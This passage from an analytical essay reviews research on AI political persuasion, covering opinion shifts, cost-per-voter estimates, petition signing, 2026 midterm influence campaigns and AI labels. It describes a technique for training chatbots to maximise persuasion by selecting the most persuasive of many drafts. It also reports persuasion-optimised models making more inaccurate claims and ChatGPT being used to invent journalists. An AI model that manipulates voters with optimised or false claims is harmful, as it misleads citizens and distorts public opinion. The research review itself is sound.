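Firm opponents can therefore change their views a lot, at least in the minutes after a conversation. But only 99 of them took part, which is why the interval is so wide. Psychedelics are also not an issue that defines either party, so these people were opponents by opinion rather than by party identity. The result is therefore weak evidence about how a Republican would respond to an essay on guns.

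Other chatbot experiments also found larger effects among people who disagreed. The most persuasive set-up in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* shifted opinion by an estimated 16 points on average but 26 among those who initially disagreed, as Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that attitudes shifted mainly among non-supporters.

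### Which attitudes resist, and whom people trust

The kind of attitude may matter as much as the side a person is on. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, Argyle (2025) lists attitudes that tend to resist change, such as partisanship, vote choice, prejudice against other groups and views on highly moralized issues. Views on specific policies that get less attention are more flexible. This distinction fits the large effects on psychedelics and the small ones on Harris and Trump, as well as the Stanford team's smaller effect on the weapons ban than on the smoking ban. It fits Study 3 less well, because those messages moved opinion by an average of 3.15 points across policies that included a carbon tax, which also divides the parties.

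Opponents may respond differently to a message depending on whether they think AI or a person wrote it. Walsh describes four experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek in which participants read arguments against their own views. Everyone read the same text, but the researchers told some participants that it came from AI and others that it came from a person. People were more open to the arguments when they thought AI had produced them, partly because they assumed AI had no wish to persuade them. This openness could help a message reach opponents, even though it is not the same as a changed opinion. The Stanford messages would have had little of this advantage, because almost all readers thought a human had written them.

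That trust is fragile. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held. Those who first read a short warning that the model was biased against their party changed their minds less. What Lin and colleagues told their participants therefore matters. According to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. But Lin and colleagues write in their supplement that they told participants in the US experiment the AI was neutral, and revealed its instructions to persuade only afterwards. Opponents might have been more guarded with a chatbot that openly worked for the other side's campaign.

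### A design that could separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would include some policies that Democrats favour and some that Republicans favour, with AI messages for and against each. Researchers would randomly assign members of both parties to read one of these messages or an unrelated text. If Republicans are harder to persuade in general, they would move less than Democrats whatever the message argued. If each party resists the other's causes, Democrats would move less when they read conservative messages. If Coppock is right, the two parties would move by similar amounts for every message.

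Some of the messages should defend a policy with arguments that suit the values of the party that opposes it. If a conservative case for a weapons ban shifted Republicans' views as much as Democrats', the original messages probably suited Republicans' values poorly. To test for motivated reasoning, the researchers could borrow an idea from Little and Nunnari and vary whether people learn which party endorses a policy before or after they read the arguments. The order should not affect the final view of someone who weighs all the information rationally. If it does, the party label has probably changed how people read the arguments.

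Such an experiment would need about 2,000 participants in each condition, instead of 500, to measure the difference between the two parties' responses as precisely as Study 2 measured average effects. With equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, the margin of error for that difference is about twice the margin for the average effect, and halving a margin of error takes four times as many people.

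## How much political danger the findings show

The AI messages moved opinion by 2 to 4 points among people paid to read them. The political danger depends on how many people would read such messages outside a survey and whether a change of opinion leads to a change in behaviour, neither of which the Stanford experiments measured.

### How the authors' warnings changed

In 2023, Bai and colleagues ended the abstract of their preprint with a call for "immediate attention" to identifying and regulating misuse, and Bai told Stanford HAI that the findings called for "immediate consideration of regulations". According to the announcement, even a few points could matter across a whole voting population. That is true only if much of the population reads the message. If one voter in twenty reads it and those readers move by 3 points, average support rises by 0.15 points. Messages from the other side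 could offset some of that gain.

In the 2025 paper, Bai and colleagues are less certain about what to do. They still want policymakers to feel some urgency, but write that it is "difficult to confidently recommend public policy", partly because it is unclear how people will use the technology. They expect some uses to be beneficial, such as helping citizens who write poorly argue for their views. They expect others to change little, such as campaigns using AI to draft speeches and slogans they would have written anyway.

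Mass impersonation is the harmful use they describe in most detail. One operator could pose as thousands of citizens in comment sections, text messages and letters to newspapers. Legislators who received such letters could misjudge what their constituents want. A thousand fake letters give a false picture of public opinion even if they persuade nobody. The most relevant Stanford result is therefore that about 94% of people who read an AI message did not attribute it to AI.

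Readers have since become more suspicious. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed Americans AI-written policy messages in July 2024. Of those told nothing about the author, 31% thought it was AI, 39% thought it was a person and the rest were unsure. The two surveys asked about authorship differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large.

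Bai and colleagues did not test misinformation, for ethical reasons, but they infer that persuasive AI misinformation is "very likely now possible", given their own results, the availability of models with few safeguards and other research on AI-written propaganda. This is reasonable as a claim about what the models can do, but the experiments did not measure how persuasive false messages would be.

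In November 2025 Willer told Walsh that shifts this small would not by themselves "destabilize society". But he thought foreign or domestic actors might use artificial agents to flood social media during the 2026 midterm elections and deepen political divisions. This worry rests partly on the messages' stronger effects among existing supporters.

### The cost of reaching voters

The case for less worry starts from the difficulty of getting anyone to pay attention. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, point out that a voter must receive a message before accepting it, and that most experiments skip the first step. In two survey experiments with 10,417 participants, they found chatbots about as persuasive as videos of human advocates and campaign advertisements. They then estimated what each method would cost outside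 a survey:

*cost per persuaded voter = cost of one exposure ÷ chance that the exposure persuades someone*

For the chatbots, the researchers put that chance at 5%, roughly the effect that remained five weeks after a conversation. They bought ads on Meta's platforms to estimate the cost of starting conversations with strangers, and compared it with the price of YouTube ads that viewers can't skip.

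| Method | Cost of one exposure | Assumed chance of persuading | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, reached through a Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5% | $74 |
| Chatbot, reached through a Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5% | $53 |
| Chatbot, with participants paid through Prolific | $2.39 | 5% | $48 |
| YouTube campaign video | $0.05 | 0.05% | $100 |

The chatbots look cheaper than the video, but this depends on how much of each effect Chen and colleagues assumed would survive in the real world. The video also had an effect of about 5 percentage points after five weeks, but they assumed that only 1% of it would survive, while the chatbots would keep all of theirs. The 12 academics and campaign practitioners they consulted gave estimates for the video ranging from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. Chen and colleagues chose the lowest estimate because real campaigns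 often have minimal effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion.

With the median answer, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbots. Even if only about 2% of its effect survived, it would match their cost per persuaded voter. It is reasonable to treat the video and the chatbots somewhat differently, because people who choose to talk to a chatbot are presumably paying attention. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that survey participants may be easier to persuade, or more willing to engage, than people who arrive through an advertisement. The estimate is stronger evidence that the costs are uncertain than that chatbots are cheap.

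Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1, only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would gain about 57,000 votes, or one for every 2,300 people reached. This estimate may be too high, since people tend to respond more readily to universities than to other organisations. Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots "likely do not pose a substantial persuasion threat" at present, but expected the risk to grow.

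Chen and colleagues' estimate doesn't cover fixed messages like the Stanford ones. A campaign pays the same to deliver a leaflet or text message whether a person or an AI wrote it, so AI saves only the cost of writing. That saving matters more on social media, where posting is free and an operator may want thousands of different posts. Chen and colleagues accept that flooding social media could be more cost-effective than using chatbots.

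The later experiments by three of the same researchers weaken the reassuring conclusion, because newer chatbots clearly outperformed campaign videos. On immigration, the chatbots' effect was about one and a half times the video's. If that advantage lasted, it would cut the chatbots' cost per voter by about a third, but Chen and colleagues measured opinion only immediately afterwards. Campaigns would also still have to get people to start talking to the chatbot, however good it was.

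People might instead take their political questions to chatbots without an advertisement prompting them. So far, relatively few do so for elections. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. It also describes an analysis of chat records in which people asked for political facts much more often than for judgments such as whom to vote for.

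### Newer models and better training

The effect of a single text from a 2022 model may understate what AI can do. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested how well 19 models could persuade British adults on 707 political issues. Some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. Conversations with GPT-4o moved opinion by 2.9 points more than the message did (a 41% advantage), and conversations with GPT-4.5 by 3.6 points more (52%). These figures imply that the messages alone moved opinion by about 7 points, well above the Stanford effects. But the studies differed in country, issues and questions, so the gap doesn't reliably measure progress since 2022.

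The researchers also trained models to persuade. In their most successful method, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn. A second model, trained on about 56,000 earlier conversations, predicted which reply would change the person's mind most, and the chatbot sent that one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as a much larger version of GPT-4o. Safeguards at the leading companies would not stop someone from doing this with a model on their own computer.

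Across the experiments, training a model for persuasion made it as much as 51% more persuasive, and prompting it to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive. Giving the model personal information about the reader added only about 0.4 points. This small gain is somewhat reassuring, because Bai and colleagues feared that tailoring messages to individuals could amplify the other harms.

The British researchers also contacted participants again a month later, which the Stanford team had not done. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. Human persuasion lasted about as long as AI persuasion in the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, where the effects of the chatbot and the human video both fell from about 13 percentage points to about 5 over five weeks. If the Stanford effects faded at a similar rate, 2 to 4 points would become about 1 or 1.5, though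 the effect of a short text might fade faster than that of a conversation.

Greater persuasiveness often came with lower accuracy. Overall, the researchers' fact-checking system rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when researchers prompted it to use facts and evidence. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

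The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the cause of the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it did not become more persuasive. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether lying helps. Even so, a campaign could spread many false claims just by seeking the most persuasive chatbot it can get.

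These results show that AI can be more persuasive than the Stanford experiments found, but they come from the same kind of setting. Participants could leave after two exchanges and stayed for seven on average, which suggests that they were interested. They had still signed up for paid surveys, and the researchers doubt whether other people would sit through long political conversations with a machine.

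### From opinions to actions

Both sides of this argument use survey answers to predict political behaviour. In two experiments published in April 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues measured behaviour directly. They recruited 14,779 British adults and had leading AI models try to persuade them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. A control group talked to an AI model about a non-political topic. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address and submitted the form.

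The conversations increased petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. AI can therefore lead people to take political action as well as change their answers on a scale. Donations were harder to influence. In the first experiment, participants could donate some of a bonus payment to the organisation behind the petition, and the conversations raised the average donation by 8 pence.

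The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.18. These correlations are imprecise because there are so few data points: a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.5 to 0.5 for the first and a wider one for the second, so a moderate relationship remains possible.

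The results for particular strategies strengthen the evidence of a mismatch between changing opinions and changing behaviour. Supplying information about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, raising the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points. Letting the model combine all the techniques raised it by 23.7 points. The effects on behaviour also came mainly from people who already supported the cause.

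This makes it harder to judge the danger from the Stanford results, which could understate or overstate it. A message that barely changes a supporter's opinion might still get that person to sign a petition or call a legislator, and a chatbot that moves opinion by 15 points might not produce any more action than one that moves it by 5. Mobilizing supporters may also be more practical for a campaign than persuasion, since the campaign often knows who its supporters are and how to contact them.

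Petitions are an easy test of persuasion, though, because signing takes a minute and participants could sign straight after an AI model urged them to. Voting happens on a fixed day, possibly weeks after the conversation, and the experiments did not measure it.

### The 2026 midterms and influence campaigns

Political use of AI grew quickly in the months before the November 2026 midterms. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that this spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. The multiple is so large mainly because the 2024 total was at most about $62,000.

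Campaigns also started using conversational AI. Deseret News (2026) describes Convos, a company that tries to reach voters by sending mass text messages for campaigns, hoping they will start talking with a chatbot built to promote the candidate. WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* reports that it is hard to establish how many campaigns do anything similar. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that such chatbots could also give voters false information or make promises the campaign doesn't endorse.

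Foreign operators came closest to the impersonation that the Stanford team feared. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write articles in their names. The operation aimed to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, and some legitimate outlets published them (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Defences were also weakening. Sources told DiMolfetta (2026, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*) that the federal government was cooperating less with states and industry before the midterms.

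Spending totals and counts of fabricated articles don't measure persuasion. Without AI, campaigns might have spent much of the same money promoting ads made by people, and a count of articles doesn't show how many people read or believed them. Comparing election results in places with and without AI ads wouldn't isolate the ads' effect either, because campaigns advertise most where they expect a close race. A campaign could measure the effect of its AI messages by withholding them from a random group of voters and comparing that group's opinions and turnout with everyone else's.

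### Whether labels would help

Bai and colleagues list several possible responses without recommending one in particular. They include mandatory disclosure of AI-written political content, digital watermarks, software that detects AI text, models that refuse questionable requests, and teaching people about AI. Disclosure has attracted the most legislative interest. The European Union's AI Act includes labelling requirements, and members of the US Congress proposed similar rules in 2023.

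Gallegos, Willer and their colleagues tested whether telling people that AI wrote a message makes it less persuasive. They showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies: research on geoengineering the climate, importing medicines, paying college athletes, and making social media platforms liable for harmful content. They told a random third of participants that an expert AI model had written the message and another third that a human policy expert had. The rest saw no label.

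Support rose by 9.7 points on average, but this is only a before-and-after change, since everyone read a persuasive message. Labeling the messages as AI-written made almost no difference, changing the effect by 0.11 points compared with no label, with an interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The label could therefore have removed at most about a sixth of the messages' effect, and probably removed less. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so the result was not due to people ignoring it.

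Older participants may be an exception, since they responded less favorably to messages with the AI label than to those with the human label. This result is only just significant after correction for multiple tests, and the paper's abstract lists age among the characteristics that made no difference.

The researchers chose policies that are little known and not very polarized because they reasoned that people with weak opinions are easier to persuade, which makes it easier to see whether a label reduces persuasion. But a label might matter more on an issue like gun control, where readers who dislike the message are looking for a reason to dismiss it. Or it might make the message more persuasive, since people in Lu, Tormala and Duhachek's experiments were more open to opposing arguments when they thought AI had written them.

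Chen and colleagues found a similar result to the labelling experiment's on immigration, a more divisive issue. Their chatbot introduced itself as a person to some participants and as an AI to others, and they found no difference in persuasion, immediately or five weeks later. Neither experiment included a label identifying who paid for the message and what they want. That might work better than a label saying that AI wrote it, since DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a warning about political bias made ChatGPT less persuasive.

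Labels can serve other purposes. A legislator who knew that AI had written a thousand letters would read them differently, even if the arguments were just as convincing. But someone impersonating citizens has every reason to leave the label off, and ordinary campaigns often do too. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos in 2026 carried no disclosure. *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Ridout and Franz, 2026) attributes this to a patchwork of state laws. No federal law governs the use of AI in elections.

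Having the models refuse requests would not depend on users being honest, but it is hard to make them refuse only the harmful ones. In the experiments that Chen and colleagues ran with newer models in August and November 2025, the chatbots argued as instructed in every conversation except one. These were ordinary arguments about tuition and wages, and a model that refused to make them would also refuse to help a citizen write to a legislator. Bai and colleagues suggest that models refuse requests to support false political claims in particular. The leading chatbots already do part of this. In the tests Ahmed describes, they consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories. But someone who runs a freely available model on their own computer can avoid such safeguards.
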